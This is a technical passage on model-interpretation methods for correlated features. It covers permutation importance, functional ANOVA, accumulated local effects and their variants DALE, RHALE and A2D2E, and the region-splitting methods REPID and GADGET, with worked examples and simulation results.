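Permutation importance has the same weakness as PD because shuffling a column also pairs one row's value with another row's remaining features. Hooker and colleagues call both methods, along with ICE curves, "permute-and-predict". Errors in importance scores are easy to count in a simulation because the correct ranking is known.

The main simulation by Hooker and colleagues has ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a linear response with very little noise. The first five features have a coefficient of 1. The others have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter is either 0 or 0.9. They drew 2,000 observations at a time and fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden nodes and a linear model.

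All three models ranked the features correctly when the features were independent, but only the linear model still did at a correlation of 0.9. The forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. An analyst who discards the lowest-ranked features one by one would therefore keep two near-duplicates and could discard a more useful feature.

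More data only partly solved the problem. In a variant of the simulation, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, which should place them at an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. As the sample grew towards 5,000, their excess importance disappeared under weak correlation, but under strong correlation their rank fell and still stayed at 5 or above.

A two-feature version shows where the extra importance comes from. The features have a correlation parameter of 0.9, and the response is x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ is irrelevant. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 forests on 200 points each and plotted contours of the average prediction. The contours were nearly vertical where there was data, as they should be when only x₁ matters, but diagonal in the empty corners. Because trees split in different places, some fill a corner with values from the data beside it and others with values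 from the data above or below it, and the forest averages them. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners, which changes their predictions and makes x₂ appear important.

The ICE curves in this experiment followed the true relationship fairly well near the data but departed from it elsewhere. The forests' errors came mainly from bias and were similar from one training set to the next, while the networks' errors came mainly from variance. Retraining a network several times and comparing the PD curves will therefore often reveal the problem, but retrained forests may produce similar curves that are still wrong.

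Hooker and colleagues compare four replacements for permutation importance. Each needs at least one more model, either of the response or of the features, hence the phrase "no free variable importance" in the paper's full title.

| Measure | What happens to the feature | Retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance | New values drawn to suit the other features | No |
| Dropped-feature importance | Removed | Yes |
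| Permute-and-relearn | Shuffled | Yes |
| Condition-and-relearn | New values drawn to suit the other features | Yes |

With squared error and an ideal model, all four estimate how much prediction worsens when only the other features are available. In the simulations, they also ranked the features the same way, up to random variation. But this is a different notion of importance. For a linear model, it is proportional to the feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features don't explain. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, each keeps only 1 − 0.81 = 19 per cent of the importance it would have if they were independent. Two strong features can therefore both look minor because each can stand in for the other. Hooker and colleagues advise removing or permuting such pairs together and retraining.

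They prefer condition-and-relearn because retraining alone is not always enough. They added noise features that correlated at 0.7 with real ones but contributed nothing further to the response, then tested at the 5 per cent level whether the noise features were important. With permute-and-relearn, these features tested as important far more than 5 per cent of the time in many settings. The rate stayed near 5 per cent with values drawn from the correct conditional distribution, and also with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations among them.

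On real bike-rental data, temperature ranked high in a random forest's built-in permutation importance but low under permute-and-relearn. Selecting features by the built-in score might have kept temperature instead of the year.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reran a test case of Hooker and colleagues and again found that unrestricted shuffling misstated the importance of the two correlated features. Knockoffs brought the scores close to the truth for a linear model and a neural network, while the forest's scores varied more. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) likewise suggests conditional sampling as a possible solution for permutation importance. These fixes don't carry over directly to effect curves, because averaging predictions over the conditional distribution produces an M plot, which has omitted-variable bias.

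### Weighting the curve by the data

Hooker had proposed a different way to draw curves in 2007, in *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables*. A functional ANOVA splits f into a constant, one function per feature, one per pair of features, and so on. To find the effect of a single feature, the method looks for a function $g_s$ of that feature and a function $g_{\bar s}$ of all the others that together come as close to f as possible, by minimising

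$$\int\big(f(x)-g_s(x_s)-g_{\bar s}(x_{\bar s})\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Here p is the density of the data, so where p is close to zero, f can take almost any value without changing the result. The function $g_{\bar s}$ captures the other features' contributions, so the curve $g_s$ avoids the bias of the M plot. If f is additive and the features are not perfectly dependent, the minimum is zero and the true effects attain it.

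When the dependence is perfect, the method has no unique answer. On the four-point data, p is positive only on the diagonal, where f is 1, 4, 9 and 16. Assigning all of v² to x₁, all of it to x₂, or half to each fits equally well, with no error. Weighting removes the influence of invented combinations, but it can't supply the observations needed to separate the two effects. Near-perfect correlation causes a milder version of this problem, because the split then depends on a few points off the diagonal.

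The method is also hard to apply in practice, because the analyst has to estimate p, which rarely works well with many features, and fit the high-dimensional $g_{\bar s}$ at the same time as the curve. *functionalANOVA* (2019), a software package based on Hooker's paper, estimates the density from the data and uses it to weight a grid of points. Apley and Zhu object that the method must solve for all its component functions together, whereas PD and ALE can treat one feature at a time.

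A related but less demanding method fits an additive model, with one curve per feature, to the predictions of f at the observed points. It needs no density estimate or invented inputs. Hooker and colleagues recommend plotting these curves and cite work by Tan and others in which such plots represented a model's overall behaviour better than combinations of local explanations did. But the additive model leaves out interactions, so if f contains strong ones, the curves describe a simplified version of f.

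*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) splits a neural network's predictions into one function per feature and a remainder for interactions, using projections that avoid counting the overlap between features twice. On a synthetic benchmark with known functions, it reached a reproduction score of 0.989, against 0.966 for a common SHAP estimator. To isolate a feature, the method feeds the network inputs in which every other feature is zero or at a baseline value. When features are correlated, many of those inputs will be as unlike the training data as the ones PD creates, although the paper lists avoiding unlikely feature combinations as an advantage over PD.

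## How do accumulated local effects avoid unobserved combinations?

The M plot is biased because it compares different apartments, and the larger ones also have more rooms. Accumulated local effects (ALE) instead compare predictions for two copies of the same apartment, each with a slightly altered surface. Both copies have the same number of rooms, so the difference in predictions shows the effect of surface alone. Both also stay close to a real apartment.

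### From slopes to a curve

For a model with a derivative, Apley defines ALE in three steps:

1. Take the slope of f in the direction of the feature, with the other features fixed. This is the local effect.
2. At each value z of the feature, average the slopes over the conditional distribution of the other features.
3. Integrate the average slopes from the feature's lower end, $z_0$, up to v, and subtract a constant c so that the curve averages zero over the data.

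$$\mathrm{ALE}(v)=\int_{z_0}^{v}\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar s}\mid X_s=z}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(z,X_{\bar s})\right]dz-c$$

Accumulated local effects average slopes over the conditional distribution. Using this distribution keeps the calculation near the data, as in an M plot, and averaging slopes instead of predictions excludes the other features' own effects.

For the model x₁ × x₂, with data spread evenly along the diagonal from (1,1) to (4,4), the slope in the direction of x₁ is x₂. Since x₂ = x₁ on the diagonal, the slope at x₁ = z is z. Integrating it from 1 to v gives (v² − 1)/2, a curve that steepens and rises by 7.5 between 1 and 4. PD also rises by 7.5, but in a straight line. The M plot rises by 15 because it contains the effects of both features.

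*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) compares ALE, M plots and PD on a model with two features that always have the same value, between 0 and 1. The model predicts 1 − x₁ − x₂ when x₁ + x₂ < 1 and 0 otherwise, so on the observed data the prediction stops changing once both features reach 0.5. The ALE curve falls with slope −1 until 0.5 and is flat afterwards. The M plot also flattens at 0.5 but falls twice as fast before that. PD follows (1 − x₁)²/2, which keeps falling until x₁ = 1, because it averages in combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 0.7 with x₂ = 0.1.

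### The estimate on four data points

Real data rarely contain many points with exactly the same feature value, and a tree's slope is zero everywhere except at its jumps. The standard estimator therefore divides the feature's range into K intervals and replaces slopes with differences across them. Let interval k run from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contain the $n_k$ data points in the set $I_k$, and let k(v) be the interval that contains v. Then

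$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big[f\big(z_k,x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big)-f\big(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big)\Big]-c.$$

Apley puts the interval edges at quantiles of the feature, so every interval holds about the same number of points. For the four-point data, the edges are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The lowest point lies on the first edge and goes into the first interval.

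| Interval of x₁ | Data points | Differences in f | Average | Accumulated at upper edge | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (x₁ = 1) | – | – | – | 0 | −4 |
| 1 to 2 | (1,1) and (2,2) | 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 to 3 | (3,3) | 9 − 6 = 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 4 | (4,4) | 16 − 12 = 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

The centring constant is the average accumulated value over the data, with each point counted at its interval's upper edge, which gives (1.5 + 1.5 + 4.5 + 8.5)/4 = 4. Apley's R package (*R/ALEPlot.R*) instead averages the accumulated values at each interval's two edges, so it would subtract 2.75. Its curve would have the same shape but sit 1.25 higher.

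The estimate rises by 8.5, while the exact curve for data spread continuously along the diagonal rises by 7.5. The estimate rises more because three of the four points lie at the upper edge of their interval, where x₂ and therefore the slope are largest. Denser data and narrower intervals would shrink this gap.

The calculation uses eight predictions. Four are for the data points, and the other four are for (2,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (3,4), which are each one unit away from a data point. PD also needed distant combinations such as (4,1).

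ALE shrinks the region in which an analyst has to trust the model, but when two features always move together, the data contain no information about what happens even one unit off the line. The three other models described in the previous section all fit these four points perfectly, but they don't all have the same ALE curves. For the tree that splits only on x₁, the uncentred ALE values of x₁ are 0, 3, 8 and 15, and the curve for x₂ is flat. For the polynomial 3x₁² − 5x₁x₂ + 3x₂², the values for x₁ are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

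### Why the other feature's effect cancels

Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂². For a data point in interval k, the difference is

$$\big(z_k+x_2^2\big)-\big(z_{k-1}+x_2^2\big)=z_k-z_{k-1}.$$

Both predictions contain the same x₂², so it cancels in the difference, regardless of its value or how strongly x₂ correlates with x₁. Apley compares this to paired differences in statistics, where an experimenter measures the same subject twice so that differences between subjects drop out. If the model does not use x₁, every difference is zero and the ALE curve is flat, whereas the M plot can be steep.

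ALE has the additive recovery property, meaning that whenever f is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's ALE curve matches that feature's function up to a vertical shift. PD also has this property, so both methods give a gain of 195 between 25 and 90 square metres in the apartment example.

PD and ALE can give different results for products. PD always returns the feature's own factor times a constant, and ALE does too when the feature is independent of the others. On the diagonal data, however, ALE returns a curve proportional to v² instead of v, because points with a high x₁ also have a high x₂ and therefore a steeper slope in x₁.

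### Reading a second-order effect

ALE also extends to a pair of features. The analyst divides the plane of the two features into rectangular cells and, for each data point, calculates how much the effect of the first feature changes across the cell in the direction of the second. With edges $z_{k-1}, z_k$ for the first feature and $w_{m-1}, w_m$ for the second, and the other features left as they are, this is

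$$\big[f(z_k,w_m)-f(z_{k-1},w_m)\big]-\big[f(z_k,w_{m-1})-f(z_{k-1},w_{m-1})\big].$$

In an additive model, the two brackets are equal and the result is zero. The estimator averages these values within each cell and accumulates them in both directions. It then subtracts the ALE main effects of the resulting surface, leaving only the interaction, and finally subtracts a constant.

On the filled diagonal, the product model's interaction is −(v − w)²/2. It is zero on the diagonal itself, where the main effects, v²/2 and w²/2 before centring, already add up to the prediction v². At (4,1) the main effects add up to 8.5, and the interaction of −4.5 brings the total to the correct 4. By contrast, the PD decomposition of the same model has a nonzero interaction at (4,4), although that combination occurs in the data.

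The surface is easy to misread because it contains no main effects. Apley illustrates this with US census data on 30,162 people. A boosted-tree model uses 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and the plots show its output in log-odds. The main effect of age peaks at around 50. The main effect of weekly working hours rises until about 50 hours, most steeply between 30 and 50.

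Between 35 and 80 hours a week, the interaction surface rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Longer hours still raise the predicted chance of a high income for 75-year-olds, because the surface leaves out the main effect of hours. Adding that effect back gives a rise of about 0.6.

| Change from 35 to 80 hours (log-odds) | Age 25 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of hours | about +1.1 | about +1.1 |
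| Interaction with age | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Sum | about +1.4 | about +0.6 |

The main effect and the sum for 25-year-olds follow from Apley's other figures. An increase of 0.6 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and an increase of 1.4 by about 4. Working longer goes with higher predicted income at both ages, but the increase is much smaller at 75.

### What it costs

Each data point lies in only one interval, so an ALE curve takes two model calls per point, or 2n in total, however many intervals there are. PD with K grid values per feature takes K × n calls. For a pair of features, ALE takes 4n calls and PD takes K² × n. With K = 50, PD needs 25 times as many calls as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

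| Census example, on a laptop | ALE | PD |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | about 9 seconds (500 intervals) | about 9 minutes (100 grid values) |
| Age and hours together | about 15 seconds (50 intervals per feature) | about 35 minutes (20 grid values per feature) |

The PD and ALE plots were nearly identical for this model, so the extra minutes spent computing PD gained little. The comparison predates the fast exact PD algorithms, which remove much of ALE's speed advantage on tree models. The advantage remains for neural networks and other models without tree leaves to count.

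Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, state that ALE needs 2Kn model calls, twice as many as PD. That count seems to be a mistake, because ALE needs predictions for each point only at the edges of the point's own interval. In their own timings, ALE took less than half as long as PD.

### How wide should the intervals be?

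The ALE curve is a straight line within each interval, so wide intervals smooth out bends. Narrow intervals contain few points, so their averages are noisy. In *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, Fritz demonstrates both problems with 100 simulated points and two correlated features. When the model was additive, ten intervals gave a reasonable curve, and using more was safe because all points in an interval have the same difference in prediction. When the model multiplied the two features, 25 intervals did worse than ten at high values of x₁ because each interval held only four points, so a few unusual values of x₂ could distort the average.

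An error in one interval also shifts every later value on the curve, because each value builds on the earlier ones. Errors in a PD curve don't carry over in this way.

Models with jumps, such as trees, are even harder. One of Fritz's models predicts 10 when x₁ is between 4.9 and 5.1, and 0 otherwise. With 20 or 30 intervals, the ALE curve was completely flat because both edges of the interval around 5 lay outside this narrow band, so every difference was zero. With 50 intervals, the curve showed the band, but only because the two data points inside it happened to fall into different intervals. In another example, the model's jumps depended on x₂, and with 50 intervals, two data points determined the height of one step. The curve dropped by 3 there, but it would have dropped by only 1 if one of the points had had a slightly higher x₂.

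Quantile edges don't guarantee short moves either. The dataset of six apartments has none between 30 and 80 square metres. An interval across that gap contains only the five-room apartment of 80 square metres, and the estimator has to predict its price as if it measured 30. Five rooms in 30 square metres is almost the same unrealistic combination that ALE was meant to avoid.

### Using gradients: DALE

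DALE, short for differential ALE, avoids moving the points at all. It reads the model's slope at each observed point and multiplies the average slope in each interval by the interval's width, Δx:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{DALE}}(v)=\Delta x\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

The slope of the polynomial above in the direction of x₁ is 6x₁ − 5x₂, which is 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four data points. DALE therefore gives 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 8.5, the same as for the product model. The two models also have the same exact ALE curve on a filled diagonal. The standard estimator gave 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the polynomial, because each one-unit move went off the diagonal and crossed a region where the polynomial bends.

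DALE is also faster than ALE when there are many features, because automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, returns the slopes for all features in one pass. Gkolemis and colleagues timed both methods on 100,000 points and a network with six hidden layers of 1,024 units. For 100 features, ALE took 15 minutes and DALE a few seconds. DALE has no speed advantage with a single feature. On bike-rental data, ALE took 0.85 seconds and DALE 1.17. After the slopes are computed, trying other interval widths requires no further model calls.

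The accuracy test used a model that behaves mildly near the data and diverges quickly away from it. Error was measured as the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true curve, so a flat line would score about 1. ALE scored 100 with one interval, 22 with two, 0.78 with five and 0.34 with twenty. DALE stayed at or below 0.1 for small numbers of intervals. At 50 intervals, noise from a third feature made both curves inaccurate. The model was deliberately extreme, so these results show what can go wrong with wide intervals but provide little evidence of how often it does.

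The bike-rental data gave a similar result for the hour of day. With 25 intervals, the error was 0.79 for ALE and 0.03 for DALE, relative to a reference curve with 200 intervals. But the hour has only 24 values, so at least 176 of the 200 intervals contained no data, and the reference depended on the network's slopes very close to whole hours. DALE uses those same slopes, so the comparison probably favours it too much. For the other features, the number of intervals made little difference to either method.

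DALE can't explain a tree or a forest, because their slopes are zero at almost every data point and the curve comes out flat.

### Letting the widths vary: RHALE

A feature's effect may bend sharply in one part of its range and have a constant slope in another, so no single interval width suits both. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) chooses the interval edges automatically from the DALE slopes. It also reports the spread of the slopes in each interval, which measures how much the local effects differ from their average.

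Wide intervals exaggerate this spread. In the four-point example, the interval from 1 to 2 contains slopes of 1 and 2, whose sample variance is 0.5. But each value of x₁ has only one slope, so the true spread is zero, and the whole variance comes from the slope changing along the feature. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected variance in an interval is the true average variance plus the mean squared deviation of the average slope within that interval.

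The true part adds up to the same total wherever the edges are, so choosing edges that minimise the measured variance also minimises the exaggeration. With $\hat\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of the slopes in interval k, RHALE minimises

$$\sum_k\Big(1-\alpha\,\frac{n_k}{n}\Big)\,\hat\sigma_k^2\,(z_k-z_{k-1}).$$

The factor in brackets discounts intervals with many points, typically with α = 0.2. Every interval must contain a minimum number of points, typically a twentieth of the data. A dynamic programme finds the best edges on a fine grid. It reuses the slopes, so it takes a couple of seconds for up to about 100 candidate intervals.

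One test of RHALE used a model whose effect has slopes of 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 over stretches of very different length. In 30 runs with 500 points each, RHALE's average errors in both slope and spread were lower than those from any number of equal-width intervals. On a smooth quadratic model, it came close to the best equal-width setting. However, the error measure compares each estimate with the true average over the same interval, so it doesn't penalise an interval for averaging over a change in slope.

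They also trained a neural network on California house prices and treated a curve from all 15,639 training points as the truth. With samples of 1,000 points, RHALE was nearly as accurate as the best equal-width setting for both latitude and median income. This is useful because an analyst can't know in advance which setting will be best. However, RHALE has three settings of its own, and the defaults may not suit very small datasets.

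### Querying a small cube around each point: A2D2E

RHALE and DALE both need gradients. Chang and Chang wanted the accuracy of DALE for models that have none. Their method, A2D2E, keeps the intervals and the averaging of ALE but estimates each local slope from more queries. Around every data point it places a small cube with edges of length δ and queries the model at all the corners. The slope is the average prediction at the corners on the upper side of the feature, minus the average on the lower side, divided by δ:

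$$\hat\beta_i=\frac{\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-}}{\delta}$$

For the product model at (3,3) with δ = 1, the upper corners give 12.25 and 8.75, and the lower ones give 8.75 and 6.25. The averages are 10.5 and 7.5, which gives the correct slope of 3. The choice of corners comes from the theory of experimental design. For a straight-line fit inside a box, measuring at the corners is "D-optimal", meaning that it minimizes the joint uncertainty of the fitted coefficients.

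The main test used additive functions, for which PD and ALE have the same correct answer. The model was a k-nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the responses of the closest training points and extrapolates badly. The table shows the average error for the function x₁ + x₂² with a third, irrelevant feature. In the dependent settings, the other features equal x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (low dependence) or 0.05 (high dependence).

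| Dependence | PD | M plot | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Low | 0.093 | 0.364 | 0.112 | 0.201 | 0.083 |
| High | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.122 | 0.199 | 0.091 |

When the features were independent, PD was the most accurate method for all six such functions. Under high dependence, A2D2E was the most accurate for five, and PD was slightly more accurate for the sixth. The standard ALE estimate was more accurate than PD in only seven of the twelve dependent cases, so correlation between features doesn't guarantee that ALE will be closer to the truth. With a few hundred noisy observations and a model whose predictions change abruptly, ALE's sampling error can be larger than PD's extrapolation error.

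DALE is at a disadvantage in this test because a nearest-neighbour model has few useful slopes. Chang and Chang repeated the test with the quickly diverging model, where exact slopes are available. With five intervals, the errors were 10.03 for ALE, 1.62 for DALE and 1.60 for A2D2E. DALE and A2D2E differ by much less than the uncertainty of about 0.16 on each error, so A2D2E has no clear accuracy advantage when gradients exist.

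A2D2E calls the model at every corner of a cube, and with p features a cube has 2^p corners. Eight features therefore require 256 calls per data point, and 20 features require more than a million. The same calls serve all features at once, which helps when p is small. Computing all curves on 500 points took A2D2E 0.13 seconds with four features, compared with 0.11 for ALE, and 0.65 seconds with eight, compared with 0.22 for ALE. Chang and Chang recommend ordinary ALE when the model extrapolates reasonably well, because it requires less computation.

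### Empty cells, unordered categories and linked data

Placing the interval edges at quantiles leaves no empty intervals for a single numerical feature. If many points have the same value, some quantiles coincide and the R code merges them. This merging reduces its default of 40 intervals to three on the four-point data.

For pairs of features, though, correlation leaves whole areas of the plane empty. On the four-point data, only three of the nine cells contain a point. The code fills each empty cell with the value from the nearest occupied cell. According to R-universe's *Package 'ALEPlot'*, the plot shows these filled-in areas by default, and an option covers them with black rectangles instead. The rectangles are safer for correlated features because the filled-in values are guesses.

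ALE accumulates differences along an order, but categories such as districts have no natural order. The R code creates one from the other features. For each pair of districts, it measures how much the distribution of every other feature differs between them and adds up these distances. If 80 per cent of apartments in one district have a lift and 30 per cent in another, the lift contributes 0.5 to the sum. A scaling method then places the districts on a line so that similar ones are close together. The code moves every data point to the neighbouring districts on this line and averages the changes in the prediction.

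This keeps the moves fairly realistic, but it makes the curve depend on the order of the districts. Adding a column to the dataset can change that order even if the model ignores the column. Apley's R package has had no update since 2018. The ale package's *ale ALEPlot* describes a newer implementation that its developers test against the original.

All these estimators assume that changing one row doesn't affect the predictions for other rows. That assumption fails in a graph neural network, which updates each node with information from its neighbours. *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction* (Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak, 2025) compares two methods, changing all nodes in an interval at once and changing them one at a time, on a citation network and a map of blood vessels in a mouse brain. Changing one node at a time was slower but gave more stable curves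 on small samples. The curves from the two methods didn't differ significantly, so changing all the nodes at once seems acceptable for large samples.

### A curve joined from different cases

Even with these refinements, an ALE curve adds up local effects estimated from different data points. In the four-point example, the stretch from 1 to 2 comes from the points (1,1) and (2,2), and the stretch from 3 to 4 comes from (4,4) alone. The curve rises by 8.5 in total, but no data point's prediction would rise by that amount if its x₁ went from 1 to 4, since the four ICE curves rise by 3, 6, 9 and 12.

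The same applies to the census curve for age. Its slope at each age reflects the education, jobs and working hours of people of about that age. The curve therefore doesn't show how the prediction would change for one person ageing from 25 to 60, unless age has no interactions in the model. Over a short age range, it does show the average change in the prediction for people who are already near that age. An ICE curve shows directly how a large change in a feature affects the prediction for one particular case, although it may require predictions for combinations of features that don't occur in the data.

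## When does one average curve hide opposite effects?

In the model f = x₁ × s, suppose x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and s is +1 for half of the data points and −1 for the other half, independently of x₁. The ICE curves for x₁ have slope +1 where s is +1 and slope −1 where s is −1. They average to zero at every value of x₁, so the PD curve is flat at zero. The ALE curve is also flat, because the average slope in every interval is zero.

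The PD and ALE curves of s are also flat, because x₁ averages zero. An analyst would see two flat curves for a model that uses both features in every prediction. An importance score based on how much each curve varies would be zero for both features.

Splitting the data on s reveals the opposite effects. The PD and ALE curves both have slope 1 among points with s = +1 and slope −1 among the others. The right split is obvious from the formula here, but with a black box the analyst first has to notice that the average hides something and then find the feature to split on.

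### Measuring the spread around the average

Heterogeneity is the spread of local effects around their average curve. Herbinger and colleagues measure it in the same way for PD, ALE and SHAP. Let $e_i(v)$ be the local effect for data point i at the feature value v, and let $\bar e_A(v)$ be its average over the points in a region A. The total spread in that region is

$$R(A)=\sum_{v}\sum_{i\in A}\big(e_i(v)-\bar e_A(v)\big)^2,$$

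where v runs over the feature's grid values or intervals.

For PD, the local effect is the ICE curve minus its own mean. On the grid −1, 0, 1, the switch model has two kinds of centred curve, (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and their average is zero everywhere. With two data points of each kind, the spread is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. After a split on s, every curve equals the average curve of its region, so the spread is 0.

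The centring matters because ICE curves can differ in height without any interaction. Write f as a constant c, a part g that depends only on the feature under study, a part h that depends only on the other features, and an interaction part q. The ICE curve of point i is then

$$c+g(v)+h\big(x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big)+q\big(v,x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big).$$

The term h raises the whole curve of an apartment in an expensive district. Subtracting each curve's own mean removes c and h. Subtracting the average curve then removes g, which is the same for every point. Only the interaction part is left, so the curves of an additive model have zero spread.

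For ALE, the local effects are the prediction differences within an interval. They need no centring because c and h cancel in each difference. If the analyst uses gradients instead, a bend in the curve also adds some spread. RHALE limits this spread through its choice of intervals.

The ALE measure can miss an interaction when features are correlated. For the product x₁ × x₂ on the diagonal data, the exact ALE spread is zero, although the ICE curves have different slopes.

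A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per data point, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Herbinger and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the dots and measure each dot's vertical distance from it. Since a SHAP value includes only half of a two-feature interaction, the dots for x₁ in the switch model form two lines with slopes of +½ and −½. Each SHAP value would include only a third of a three-feature interaction, so complex interactions are harder to detect with this measure.

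### REPID: splitting the curves of one feature

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, use the PD measure to search for regions. The procedure resembles the growing of a decision tree:

1. Compute the centred ICE curves of the feature under study.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the data points into two groups.
3. Measure the spread of each group's curves around the group's own average, and add the two numbers.
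4. Keep the split with the smallest sum, then repeat the search inside each group.

The drop in spread at each split, divided by the original spread, measures the strength of the interaction. The drops for all splits on one feature add up to that feature's score, and the drops for all splits in the tree add up to the share of the spread that the whole tree removes.

An earlier method, VINE, clusters ICE curves with similar slopes and then looks for a rule that describes each cluster. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and the rules can overlap. When Herbinger and colleagues tested VINE with five clusters, it still grouped clearly different curves together. REPID searches only among groups that a simple rule can describe, so it doesn't need a separate step to find the rules.

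Their main example has 500 points, six independent features and a random forest fitted to the function

$$0.2x_1+x_2\big(-8+8\cdot\mathbb{1}[x_1>0]+16\cdot\mathbb{1}[x_3=0]\big)$$

plus noise, where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The slope of x₂ is 16, 8, 0 or −8 in four groups of about equal size. The average slope is 4, which is wrong for all of them.

REPID split first on x₃, which removed 83.5 per cent of the spread, and then split both halves on x₁, which removed another 14 per cent. For the true function, the shares would be 80 and 20 per cent, so the forest had learned the interactions fairly well, though it underestimated the weaker one.

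The REPID paper also compares this score with the H-statistic, an older measure of interaction. The H-statistic is the share of variation in a two-feature PD surface that the two single PD curves can't reproduce, so it depends on the size of the features' own effects. When those effects were small, REPID correctly ranked two interactions, one twice as strong as the other, but the H-statistic was close to 1 for both.

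A forest predicts survival for 891 passengers in the Titanic data. The PD curve for age falls until about 20 and then levels off. REPID attributed 28 per cent of the spread to sex, 17 to passenger class, 13 to fare and 6 to the port of embarkation. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between birth and the age of 20 to 30. For women in the upper and middle classes or with expensive tickets, the predicted chance is high at every age. Splitting the passengers into regions removed 64 per cent of the spread, so the regional curves still hide the other 36 per cent.

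### GADGET: one set of regions for several features

REPID finds separate regions for each feature and works only with PD. GADGET, the later framework from Herbinger and colleagues, allows any local effect whose spread comes only from interactions. The analyst chooses a set S of features to explain and a set Z of features to split on. GADGET then picks the split that minimises

$$\sum_{j\in S}\big[R_j(A_{\text{left}})+R_j(A_{\text{right}})\big],$$

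the remaining spread summed over all features in S. REPID is the special case with PD, one feature in S and all the others in Z.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a noisy version of the switch model, in which the slope of x₁ is 3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. They fitted a small neural network to 500 points. The PD curve of x₁ was nearly horizontal. GADGET made a single split at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6 per cent of the spread for x₁. The PD slopes in the two regions were about 2.9 and −2.9.

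With SHAP, the analyst has to decide whether to recalculate the values inside each new region. Without recalculation, the slopes in this example stay at about half their true size. In a harder simulation, the slope of x₁ depended on a chain of conditions on four other features. With boosted trees, GADGET made a second level of splits in about 90 per cent of runs when it used PD, ALE or recalculated SHAP values, but in only 10 per cent when it used the original SHAP values. Recalculation takes more computing time, but this result suggests that it is necessary when more than two features interact.

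If no interactions remain in a region and SHAP uses the marginal distribution, the centred PD curve and the recalculated SHAP curve are identical. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise computes explanations from the data within a region to reduce disagreement between methods.

GADGET stops splitting when a region has too few points, when the tree reaches its maximum depth, or when a new split would remove less than γ times as much spread as the previous split did. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth of 3 to 6 and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25.

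This rule can stop too early when the first split removes most of the spread. In the REPID example, the first split removed 83.5 per cent, so with γ = 0.1 the next one would have to remove at least 8.35 per cent. The two splits on x₁ removed 7.4 and 6.6 per cent, so the rule would have rejected both. One of the two remaining regions would then have an average slope of −4 in the true function, hiding one group with a slope of −8 and another with no effect. Checking how much spread remains in each region is safer than relying on γ alone.

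### Testing for interactions before splitting

A fitted model's local effects vary a little even when the data contain no interactions, because the model also learns noise. Herbinger and colleagues therefore propose a permutation test called PINT to select the features for S and Z:

1. Shuffle the responses among the data points, which destroys every real effect but keeps the correlations between features.
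2. Refit the model and measure the spread for each feature.
3. Repeat this 100 or 200 times.
4. Keep the features whose spread in the original model exceeds 95 per cent of the values from the shuffled data.

In simulations with two interacting features and two irrelevant ones, PINT flagged features in about 5 per cent of runs when there was no effect. As the interaction grew, it almost always found the interacting pair and stopped flagging the irrelevant features.

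PINT also helped when a feature was only correlated with an interacting one. In another simulation, x₁ and x₂ interact and x₃ is a noisy copy of x₂. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x₃, and sometimes on a fourth feature that had no influence. With PINT, it split only on x₁ and x₂ and usually needed fewer regions.

The PINT test is unreliable when a feature's copy is easier to learn from than the original. Herbinger and colleagues made x₃ almost equal to the exponential of x₂ and let the response depend on x₁ times that exponential. The model could then learn the simple product x₁ × x₃, and PINT flagged x₃ far too often. This misleads someone studying the data, but not someone auditing a model that uses x₃.

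PINT also requires retraining the model many times, so an analyst who can only query the model can't use it.

### Splits that follow correlation

The REPID paper proves that, for a given prediction function, correlation between the feature under study and the other features doesn't affect the split criterion. But correlation can still distort the splits because ICE curves rely on extrapolation.

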